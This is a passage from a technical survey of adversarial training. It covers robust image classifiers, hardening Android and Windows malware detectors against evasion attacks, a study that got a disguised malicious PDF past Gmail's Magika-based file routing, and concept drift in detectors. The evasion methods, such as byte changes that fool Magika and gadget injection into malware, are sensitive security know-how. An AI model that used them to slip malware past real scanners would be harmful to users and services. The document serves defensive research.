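Images make a good test of adversarial training because the changes an attacker may make are easy to specify, such as at most 8/255 per pixel. Researchers can therefore compare models under the same threat model, which is much harder with programs or emails. The pixel limit describes real attacks poorly, but a defence that fails under it is unlikely to do better against attackers with fewer restrictions.

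Mądry and colleagues' early results were encouraging. On handwritten digits, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One FGSM step cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. CIFAR-10 was harder. Adversarial training lowered their network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and its accuracy under attack was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty.

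Since the figure depends so much on the attack, the field needed a common test. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that includes the gradient-free Square Attack and improved versions of PGD. In a version of the leaderboard from about late 2020, Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10, four other published defences score below 2%, and an ordinary network scores zero.

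### Overfitting, data and computing power

Training for longer can make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and tested with twenty-step PGD. After 100 passes through the data, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, dropped. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped, then fell as training continued. This is called robust overfitting, in which the model gets better at resisting attacks on its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Rice and colleagues studied it in a 2020 paper, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The obvious remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the weights that score highest.

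More training data should also help, and Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same large architecture with and without extra images, and both models are on the leaderboard. The extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

Later researchers generated the extra images with other neural networks. Bartoldson and colleagues used this method to study how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million parameters (learned weights), on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. Then they fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, one of them reduces to

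$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $L$ is the loss on test images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get.

The fit implied that the previous best model was too large for the amount of data it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of compute to train a network less than a third of the size on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A model trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. With more compute, their best model reached 73.71%.

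| Model on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean and robust accuracy mostly rose together over these years, so a given gain in robustness doesn't require a fixed loss of clean accuracy. The models compared here differ in size as well as training method, but Gowal and colleagues' pair of models shows that changing only the data can improve both kinds of accuracy.

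Scaling up adversarial training looks like a very compute-intensive way to make models robust. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. Their best model took a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates about a billionfold in compute, from one type of network on one dataset. I trust the exact ceiling much less than the finding that returns diminish.

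They also checked whether 100% was a sensible target. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. By the study's criteria, 727 of these images no longer clearly matched their labels, because they had become ambiguous or looked like a different class. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the attacked images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 invalid images, the model scores 79.49% and people 96.46%. Three team members are a small sample, but the result suggests that a minority of the model's apparent errors are faults in the test.

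### The best results so far

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench categories with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in each category. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy across the category, counting only models that Bunzel matched to an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

| Images and allowed change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean | Average cost, same architecture |
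|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. The second row covers attacks limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images' pixel values. Bunzel describes this as a weaker threat, and accuracy falls least there. Comparisons with the best ordinary model exaggerate how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because that model usually also has a better architecture. The same-architecture figures are fairer, though two of them rest on only nine or ten models.

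Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues find it inherent, and other researchers who claim that better definitions or training can reconcile the two goals. Recent models have come closer to ordinary accuracy, but a gap remains in every category.

All four leading models use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is added to a model after adversarial training. It calculates the average value of each internal feature over the training images. When a feature's value on a new image is close to this average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average. This removes small deviations that carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' model from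 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed its clean accuracy.

The extra 1.57 points are uncertain because the gradient is zero wherever MeanSparse substitutes the average. Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences with zero gradients because they risk gradient masking. MeanSparse still passes some gradients, and AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't need them, so the improvement may well be real. An attack designed for MeanSparse would be a better test.

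The leaderboard may also be out of date. Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024, so it would miss any later progress published elsewhere.

Even the best robust accuracy figures are low for a security application. At 75.28%, a model misclassifies about one in four CIFAR-10 images, either without any attack or under AutoAttack, so an attacker who can choose the image will soon find one that works.

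Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why progress has been so slow. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in that many independent directions. By one measure, natural photographs of a given class vary in only about ten, whereas the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060. These images form a region that spreads in nearly every direction and so passes close to almost any image, which means a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions spread in fewer directions were more robust, but even the most robust had regions that spread in far more than ten. This correlation doesn't establish that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust.

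### When robustness does not carry over

Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes in $S$, and its resistance to other changes has to be tested. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier kept a good deal of resistance to attacks that were limited by total distance instead of by the change per pixel. But its accuracy dropped sharply when the change per pixel went slightly above the limit used in training.

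Croce and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog to test an ordinary model and three models trained to resist small changes to each pixel. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of the images correctly. The robust models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly, and Rice and colleagues' model scored lowest. The fog had not been optimised to fool any of the models.

The linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose fog lowers the strong feature from 1 to $-0.1$ but leaves the ten weak features unchanged. The full model still has a margin of 0.9, while the model that learned to rely on the strong feature has a margin of $-0.1$ and misclassifies the image. Real fog affects many features at once, and Croce and colleagues point to a more detailed explanation based on the spatial frequency of the patterns a model uses, which is roughly how fine or coarse they are.

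Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, but Croce and colleagues report that the method helps on average across the corruptions in the same collection. This average benefit is encouraging for a camera that has to cope with whatever conditions arise, but less reassuring against an attacker, who can pick the most damaging corruption.

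## Training malware detectors against realistic attacks

Adversarial training needs a supply of attacks, and there are two ways to generate them for a malware detector. Editing an app's list of features is fast, but the result may not match any app that someone could build. Searching for changes to the app itself produces realizable examples, meaning ones that correspond to working malware.

Realizable examples are the only kind of attack a detector will meet, but generating them for training is slow. Bostani and colleagues report that editing a feature list takes at most 0.09 seconds per example, while the Android attacks they studied take over 200 seconds. They cut this to about one second by working out in advance how each possible change to an app affects its features. Even so, a single pass through the training data could take around 15 hours for a neural network, and adversarial training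 needs many passes.

### Must the training examples be working programs?

Two studies from 2023 differed on how well training on unrealizable examples protects malware detectors from realistic attacks. According to Bostani and colleagues, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues found in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that detectors trained on unrealizable examples resisted these attacks less well than detectors trained on realizable ones. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues studied detectors that read the raw bytes of Windows programs, and made several program-rewriting attacks fast enough to use in training. Bostani and colleagues report that this second study found unrealizable examples could also provide reasonable robustness, but seriously reduced performance on unmodified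 programs.

Bostani and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on the detector. They trained a linear classifier, a decision tree and a neural network on two descriptions of the same Android apps: Drebin's long list of features, of which any app has only a few, and a much shorter, denser list. For unrealizable training examples they used PGD and JSMA, another gradient-based attack on the feature list, which tends to produce less confident errors. For realizable ones they used two attacks that add harmless code to malware. Pierazzi and colleagues' greedy attack uses knowledge of the detector to pick the code that most helps the malware evade it. EvadeDroid tries pieces of code at random and keeps those that help, without any knowledge of the detector's internals.

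The neural network with Drebin's features gave the most surprising result. Training it on JSMA, whose examples need not correspond to any real app, protected it nearly as well against the greedy attack as training on the greedy attack itself, and far better against EvadeDroid. On a measure of robust accuracy that counts only the robustness gained from training, the network trained on the greedy attack reached 63.6% against that attack and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The network trained on JSMA reached 59.3% against the greedy attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

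Training on realizable examples worked much better with the shorter feature list. Neural networks and decision trees trained on EvadeDroid became robust to both attacks. A linear classifier trained on EvadeDroid reached 31.7% against the greedy attack with the shorter list, but only 0.5% with Drebin's list.

To explain this pattern, Bostani and colleagues counted how often training and the later attack each altered a given feature. In the cases they examined where robustness carried over to another attack, the two sets of features overlapped heavily. A random search can cover much of a short list of features, whereas a greedy one may keep altering the same few. On this account, a detector needs training examples that alter the features attackers will alter. Making the examples realizable doesn't guarantee this and isn't always necessary.

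Training on realizable examples has a clearer advantage in clean performance. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for ordinary training and for training on two of the attacks.

| Detector and features | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD | Trained on the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Drebin | 86.1 | 72.6 | 85.1 |
| Linear, short list | 71.3 | 51.8 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree, Drebin | 81.4 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
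| Decision tree, short list | 79.5 | 63.8 | 77.5 |
| Neural network, Drebin | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.1 |
| Neural network, short list | 82.8 | 81.5 | 82.6 |

PGD can push a malicious feature list into a region where only harmless apps occur. Adversarial training then trains the detector to label this region malicious, although no real malware could get there. A linear classifier can do this only by moving its whole boundary, so it starts to misclassify harmless apps. A neural network can bend its boundary around the unrealizable examples, so it loses little accuracy. This partly reconciles the two earlier studies. Unrealizable examples can make a detector robust, as Lucas and colleagues found, but whether they also ruin its accuracy on clean data depends largely on how flexible the model is.

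It is harder to compare robustness between detectors, because some resist attacks better than others before any adversarial training. Bostani and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative figure. If $R_v$ is the robust accuracy of the ordinary model and $R_h$ that of the hardened one, both in per cent, the relative gain is

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v} \times 100.$$

The score is the share of the ordinary model's misses that training recovered, so raising robust accuracy from 60% to 80% scores 50%. Networks were trained on JSMA with 20 different limits on the number of altered features. Against the greedy attack, 12 of the 20 scored above 50% with Drebin's features and 17 with the short list.

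I wouldn't rely much on any single figure from this study. One decision tree had a robust accuracy of 58.1% when training could alter up to 50 features, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. There is no good reason to expect such a dip, and it may be an accident of training. Repeating every run would have been a natural way to check, but the study already involved more than 1,000 models and over six months of computing. The broad patterns are more trustworthy because they appear across many models.

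Comparing the two realizable attacks is also complicated. EvadeDroid often did better than the greedy attack against neural networks trained on PGD, although it has much less information about its target. Bostani and colleagues point out that an attack's success on malware also depends on which changes it can make. When two attacks differ in both strategy and available changes, we can't tell from their success rates which difference was responsible.

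### Training on an attacker that learns

McFadden and colleagues remove this complication by giving every attacker the same gadgets, which are pieces of harmless code it can transplant into malware. They then ask whether detectors benefit more from training against the greedy attack, which they call APG, or against REPLICANT, their attacker that learns a policy from experience.

The researchers harden a detector over 15 rounds. In each round, they train a new REPLICANT policy against the current detector. The defender owns the detector, so this version of the attacker can have white-box access. It checks the detector's score after every modification and earns a reward whenever the score falls. The researchers add the unique adversarial examples produced during the policy's training to the detector's training data, then retrain the detector. As the detector improves, it becomes harder to evade,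 and the policy produces fewer new examples. When the amount of policy training was fixed, the number of new examples collapsed after five rounds, so the researchers doubled that amount every five rounds.

They hardened the same seven detectors separately on examples from APG, then ran white-box versions of both attackers against all of them. The detectors used Drebin's features, and the test malware came from the two years after their training data. The table gives attack success rates.

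| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM (linear, evened weights) | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
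| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT protected the detectors against REPLICANT and, nearly as well, against an attacker not used in their training. Training on APG protected several of them against APG only. The random forest is the clearest case. After it was trained on APG, testing it only against APG would have given an attack success rate of 7.8%, even though REPLICANT could get 77.4% of the same malware past it.

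McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the training examples. APG deterministically ranks the gadgets by how much each one lowers the score and works down the ranking, so in each round it concentrates on a small part of the catalogue. The detector learns to resist combinations from that part, but REPLICANT finds others. REPLICANT acts partly at random while it is learning, and the researchers collect its examples throughout training. The detector therefore trains on many different combinations of gadgets for each piece of malware.

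This fits Bostani and colleagues' finding that robustness carries over when training covers the features that attackers use. It may also explain why 15 rounds of training against APG did not make the linear SVM more robust, even to APG. A greedy attacker has thousands of gadgets to choose from, so it can switch to others each time the detector learns to discount a few. Bostani and colleagues advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the examples are weak or the perturbation limits are small. Here, a linear model did become robust when trained on more varied examples, though this had a drawback.

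Diversity is a plausible explanation, but the number of examples may also matter. A policy trained for thousands of episodes may produce more examples than a greedy search, and the results in the table don't separate variety from quantity. A direct test would train the detector on equal numbers of examples from each attacker.

The averages also obscure a poor result for HCC, a neural network that learns by comparing pairs of apps. After training on REPLICANT, it still let through 51.2% of APG's attempts, so the mean of 16.3% would badly mislead a company using it. After training on APG itself, the figure was 46.6%, a difference within the uncertainty of the measurements. It isn't obvious why HCC is so much weaker than the other detectors against this attack.

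Hardening initially made the detectors worse at ordinary malware detection. In the first month after training, mean F1 fell from 80.4% to 74.8% with REPLICANT training and to 77.3% with APG training, though over later years the hardened detectors did slightly better on average than the originals. The initial drop varied greatly between detectors. SecSVM fell from 78.7% to 60.8% and the linear SVM from 81.7% to 73.7%, while the random forest lost 1.5 points and DeepDrebin lost nothing. F1 doesn't show whether false alarms or missed malware increased.

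On these figures, the random forest, which isn't a neural network, offers the best trade-off. It had the lowest attack success rates in the experiment and lost little clean performance.

### When the attacker gets new capabilities

In all these tests, the attacker had exactly the gadgets the defender had trained against. A real attacker can collect more by taking apart other harmless apps, and the defender won't know which ones. McFadden and colleagues simulated this by hardening the detectors with half the gadgets and then attacking them with a growing share of the full set.

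When attacker and defender had the same half of the gadgets, REPLICANT evaded detectors trained on its own examples in 8.7% of attempts. The researchers then returned the missing gadgets to the attacker in five steps, each a tenth of the full set, and by the last step its success rate had risen to 91.3%. Against detectors trained on APG, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Training on REPLICANT's more varied examples was better at every step, but its advantage over training on APG shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5.

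A linear detector shows how robustness can disappear like this. Suppose again that a malicious program scores $+4$, that the detector flags anything above 0, and that each harmless-looking feature contributes $-0.9$. The attacker has gadgets that add features of kind A, and five of them are enough. Retraining on these attacks teaches the detector to ignore kind A, so its weight goes to zero and the attack stops working. But features of kind B, which never appeared in the attacks, still contribute $-0.9$ each. Once the attacker has gadgets for kind B, five are enough again:

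$$4 + 5 \times 0 + 5 \times (-0.9) = -0.5.$$

The detector has learned that certain features are easy to fake, but it hasn't learned that harmless code in general is no evidence that an app is free of malicious code. Retraining could even increase its reliance on kind B, because the detector still has to recognise harmless apps and can no longer use kind A to do it.

The 9.9% success rate therefore applies to one catalogue of gadgets. The test that raised it to 91.3% was severe, since it doubled the catalogue and gave the attacker white-box access. A defender who trains on the full catalogue and adds new gadgets as they turn up should do better, but has to keep finding them before attackers use them.

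Another approach is to discard features that an attacker can easily change. ERDALT, a framework published in 2025, does this. No attack can then mislead the detector by changing those features, but the detector also loses any useful evidence they carried. Monotone detectors instead keep the features but are constrained so that adding something to a program can never make it look more harmless. Using fewer features is not enough by itself. When the REPLICANT attack used a surrogate of the same design as the detector, its success rate was 98.8% when the detector used Drebin's 10,000 features and 92.5% when it used only 379.

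### Robustness to one attack and not another

New gadgets extend an attack the defender already knows, but an attacker may also use a different kind of attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests this on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that its owner updates every month with a small number of newly labelled files. AdvDA converts each program into an image, which a neural network then classifies.

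One attack, PGD, altered the pixels of that image with full knowledge of the model. The other, MalGuise, altered the program. It redirects some of the program's function calls through added code, which runs instructions that do nothing and then returns to the original path. This changes the program's structure but not its behaviour. MalGuise searches for a good set of redirections using only the detector's score.

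Li and colleagues trained separate versions of AdvDA on each attack and tested every version against both. They set the detection thresholds to give false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and averaged the attack success rates over these settings and five monthly updates. The PGD row below uses the larger of two limits on pixel changes, 8/255, and the variant that best withstood PGD at that limit.

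| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Malware detected without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| On PGD | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| On MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Each defence worked against its own attack. The detector trained on MalGuise did as badly against PGD as one with no defence. Training on PGD appears to help slightly against MalGuise, but the results vary from month to month by more than this improvement, and other versions trained on PGD did worse than the undefended detector. Li and colleagues argue that learning to ignore one attack's changes doesn't teach a model to ignore the other's, because PGD makes a tiny change to every pixel while MalGuise makes large changes in a few places.

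Of the two failures, PGD training's failure to stop MalGuise matters more for security, because it means a popular defence from image classification gave no reliable protection against an attack that someone could carry out. PGD's altered image usually corresponds to no working program, so a detector's weakness to PGD does not by itself let malware in. However, the evidence that PGD training fails against MalGuise is limited. MalGuise evaded the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time, so there was little to protect against. In a check by the same researchers, it evaded MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes, more than 90% of the time. The tests also used only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught beforehand, which left just 54 files in one month.

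Li and colleagues also found that more adversarial training can make a detector worse. The version in the table applied MalGuise only to the recent malware in the training data. When they applied it to the older malware too, MalGuise's success rate fell from 5.1% to 3.2%, but preparing the training data and model for one monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of 0.76. The detector also caught only 31.3% of unaltered malware, because the rewritten files had replaced the older originals and left it with far fewer unaltered examples to learn from. McFadden and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data without removing the originals, which seems safer.

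Since neither defence covers both attacks, Li and colleagues suggest running two detectors and flagging a file if either classifies it as malware. An attacker would then have to evade both with the same file. However, false alarms also add up, so two detectors that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files could together wrongly flag up to 1%.

### A weak component in Gmail

Attackers can evade a malware detector by keeping the file from reaching it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues found a way to do this in Gmail (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025). Thorough scanning is too slow to apply to every attachment, so Gmail identifies each file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. Magika, a neural network that Google had also released to the public, does part of this sorting. Gmail's version had the same weights as the public one, so anyone had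 white-box access to it.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used its gradients to find the most influential of these bytes and tried replacements. To keep the files usable, they changed only bytes that the program opening the file would ignore, such as those in comments. Changing at most 13 bytes made Magika misidentify files 90% of the time across seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents.

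That success rate is for Magika alone. To test the attack on Gmail as a whole, the researchers got Gmail's permission and picked a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They disguised it from Magika and older file-type tools, and removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail also uses the name to choose a scanner. Gmail delivered the file to a second account of theirs. The attack can therefore work, though a victim might hesitate to open a file with no extension, and one delivered file is little evidence of how often the attack would succeed.

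The researchers then looked for a defence and found that keeping the production model's weights secret helped at first. Attacks that changed ten bytes worked only 35% of the time when prepared on one separately trained copy. But an attacker can bring the success rate back up by training several copies and looking for changes that fool them all.

Nasr and colleagues next tried adversarial training, which had both of its usual problems. The model learned to resist about as many changed bytes as it had seen in training, and attackers who changed more succeeded almost every time. Its accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% to 97% when training allowed 10 changed bytes and to below 90% when it allowed 15. Even the smaller loss would affect a great many people on a service of Gmail's size, and the researchers did not develop the method further.

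The fix that Google deployed scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten. One round mixes the bytes enough that a change designed for one key has an unpredictable effect under another, but leaves enough of the original pattern for a model to learn from. More rounds made the classifier much less accurate. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who had trained 512 copies of the model with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

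The researchers acknowledge that changing 50 bytes is not difficult in most file formats, so the fix helps mainly by lowering the attack's success rate. It also depends on keeping a key secret. Public copies of Magika become much less useful for practice, but an attacker who obtained the key, or who had the patience to test changes against Gmail directly, could still find ones that work.

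## Threat data, drift and poisoning

Even a hardened malware detector becomes less accurate over time unless it keeps learning from new apps and malware. But attackers create some of this data, so every update gives them a chance to influence what the detector learns.

### From a new sample to a new model

Suppose someone uploads a banking trojan disguised as a torch app to an Android store. The defender needs a copy of the trojan before using it to improve a detector. Getting one might take a day if the defender scans the whole store, or months if the defender relies on victims' reports. Collecting such samples is part of threat intelligence, the gathering of evidence about real attackers, their tools and their methods.

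The sample then needs a label. Researchers with large collections usually take labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus scanners and lists their results. They call a file malware if at least a set number of scanners, such as two, flag it. On its first day, perhaps only one scanner flags the torch app, so it counts as harmless. By May, ten might flag it. A defender who retrains in March therefore teaches the detector that the trojan is harmless, while one who waits until May gets the label right but leaves the detector two months out of date.

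Even after the verdicts have settled, the choice of threshold affects the results. When McFadden and colleagues required four scanners to agree instead of two, the share of 2022 malware that their detectors missed fell from 63.8% to 46.9%. The stricter rule makes the test easier by leaving out malware that few scanners recognise, so the drop doesn't mean that better labels improved the detectors by that much.

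Analysts can examine only a small fraction of new apps, and their choice of apps also affects what the detector learns. If they check only apps that the current detector flags, they won't see a trojan that it misses. That trojan may then enter the next training set labelled as harmless.

### Drift and time-ordered tests

Android apps drift because the platform gains and loses functions, developers switch to new code libraries, and malware families appear and disappear. Attackers cause some of this drift because they keep changing their programs to avoid detection.

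Herzog and colleagues measured how fast text strings, such as permissions, function names and web addresses, change in a collection of Android apps. Of the distinct strings in the test period, 85% had never occurred in the training year. Most detectors ignore new strings because they use a fixed list of 10,000 features chosen during training. This list covers a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% afterwards, so the detectors can use almost as much of a typical app as before. Their decline in performance must therefore have other causes as well, such as familiar features that no longer indicate the same thing.

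A random split between training and test data hides this problem. If a researcher shuffles four years of apps and holds back a fifth for testing, the detector trains on malware from 2024 and is then tested on malware from 2022. The training data probably includes close relatives of most test samples. In real use, the detector would have to recognise families that did not exist when it was trained.

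*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) sets out three conditions for a fair test. All training samples must be older than all test samples. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same time, since otherwise a detector could score well by recognising an app's age. For example, if all the malware dates from 2013 and all the harmless apps from 2016, any app that uses a function introduced in 2015 must be harmless. Finally, the test must contain a realistic share of malware, because F1 depends heavily on that share.

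They also proposed a single score for performance over time, the area under time (AUT). If $f(k)$ is the detector's F1 in month $k$ of an $N$-month test, then

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{f(k) + f(k+1)}{2}.$$

AUT is the average height of the F1 curve over time. A detector with F1 scores of 80%, 50% and 30% in three successive months has an AUT of 52.5%, although its first month looked good.

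Two recent datasets make such tests easier. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. It provides labels and extracted features, and its test files come from later weeks than its training files. A separate challenge set contains malicious files that antivirus products at first failed to detect, which is useful because ordinary test sets contain mostly malware that scanners already detect.

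Hypercube is smaller and covers only Android, but spans more time. It contains 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, all from Google Play and dated by when they appeared there. About 10% are malware under the two-scanner rule. Because every app comes from the same store, a detector can't identify malware by its source, but results on Hypercube may not hold for other stores.

Even a time-ordered test can overstate a detector's performance, because some years are easier than others. McFadden and colleagues therefore trained every detector on 2021 data and again on 2022 data, and averaged the results. Without updates, mean F1 was 80.4% in the first month after training, but 26.7% over three years.

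### Retraining on 400 labels a month

The obvious remedy is to retrain, but that requires new labels, and no analyst could examine all of Hypercube's roughly 4,700 apps a month. In active learning, the detector's owner gets labels for only a small number of new samples, those expected to improve the detector most. Both McFadden and colleagues and Herzog and colleagues allow 400 labels a month, or roughly one app in twelve.

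The usual rule sends the analyst the apps about which the detector is least sure. The detector gives each app a probability of being malware and a probability of being harmless, and the rule picks the apps whose larger probability is lowest. An app with probabilities of 52% and 48% goes to the analyst long before one with 97% and 3%. This is a sensible use of an analyst's time, but it can't correct the detector's confident mistakes. If the torch app gets a 97% probability of being harmless, it will probably never reach the analyst.

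McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining the seven detectors from their hardening experiments. The table gives the three-year average F1 and the success rates of the white-box and black-box versions of REPLICANT, their attacker that learns from experience.

| How the owner maintains the detector | Clean score over time | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
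| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, then no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| New samples and new attacks in every update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning on three years of new malware nearly doubled the detectors' clean score but did almost nothing to stop REPLICANT's attacks, presumably because none of that malware had been altered in REPLICANT's way. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks but left the detectors badly out of date.

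Monthly updates after adversarial training wore away the robustness. A simple linear detector illustrates a possible reason. Adversarial training teaches it to ignore a harmless-looking feature that attackers can add to their malware. The next month's real apps include no malware with that feature added, so the feature is again good evidence that an app is harmless, and the update restores the feature's weight. An owner who tracked only the detector's score on unmodified apps would not notice the loss of robustness.

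The last method in the table prevents this by continuing to attack the detector. Each month, the owner runs one round of REPLICANT on the newly collected malware and adds the resulting adversarial examples to the update. The clean score was about as good as with active learning alone, and the detector kept nearly all its robustness. The main drawback is that the owner has to train an attacker every month.

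However, McFadden and colleagues took each attacker's policy from the detector's training period and used it unchanged for the next three years. The results therefore don't show robustness against an attacker who retrains whenever the detector changes. In their separate hardening test, the white-box attack succeeded 9.9% of the time against adversarially trained detectors, compared with 0.1% in this experiment. The tests differ in other ways, but a real attacker would probably succeed more than 0.6% of the time against the monthly updates.

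The experiment also makes labelling easier for the defender, because labels come from the dataset and are available as soon as the owner requests them. In practice, an analyst might take weeks to label a difficult app and still get it wrong.

### Older detectors and easier attacks

Drift can make a detector easier to attack even on malware it still recognises. McFadden and colleagues ran their black-box attack on malware of different ages, using only samples that every detector had caught before the attack. The success rate was 70.0% for malware from the detector's training year, 78.7% for malware from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. This is probably because drift moves malware closer to the decision boundary before pushing it across, so the attacker needs to change less.

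*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) looks for the same effect over a longer period, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. It describes each app in two ways. Static features record the permissions and other declarations in the app's files, while dynamic features count the system calls the app makes when it runs. The researchers trained seven types of model on a single year of data and tested them on later years. In other tests, they retrained the models on all the data collected so far.

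The attacks on these models used adversarial examples computed against a simple linear substitute and then passed to the real targets. The main attack was FGSM, a single-step gradient method, limited to changing a handful of features. As the gap between training and testing grew, the share of attacked samples that the models classified correctly fell further below its level when the training and test data came from the same year. The rank correlation between the gap and this drop ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps ran on real phones or in an emulator.

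The effect of retraining is less clear. According to the study, retraining on all past data reduces the loss of robustness but does not eliminate it. Yet FGSM's success rate, which counts only samples the model classified correctly before the attack, was higher with full retraining in all four settings.

| Apps and features | Clean accuracy, no updates | Clean accuracy, full retraining | FGSM success, no updates | FGSM success, full retraining |
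|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | 80.7% | 82.7% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Real phones, static | 86.1% | 87.4% | 18.2% | 23.6% |
| Emulator, dynamic | 74.3% | 60.5% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Real phones, dynamic | 78.2% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

With static features, retraining raised the share of attacked samples classified correctly from 49.8% to 56.3% in the emulator and from 59.6% to 61.5% on real phones. With dynamic features, both this share and clean accuracy fell. Old data can apparently hinder learning about new apps. But even with training restricted to the latest three years, FGSM still succeeded more often than with no updates.

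These attacks are fairly weak evidence about real malware. The researchers changed lists of features instead of building working apps, and they aimed the attacks at a substitute model. A second attack, SPSA, never succeeded because rounding its changes to valid feature values removed most of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* rightly warns against reading that as robustness. Still, its results agree with those of McFadden and colleagues that fresh data without attacks in it doesn't reliably make a detector robust.

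### Learning from five samples

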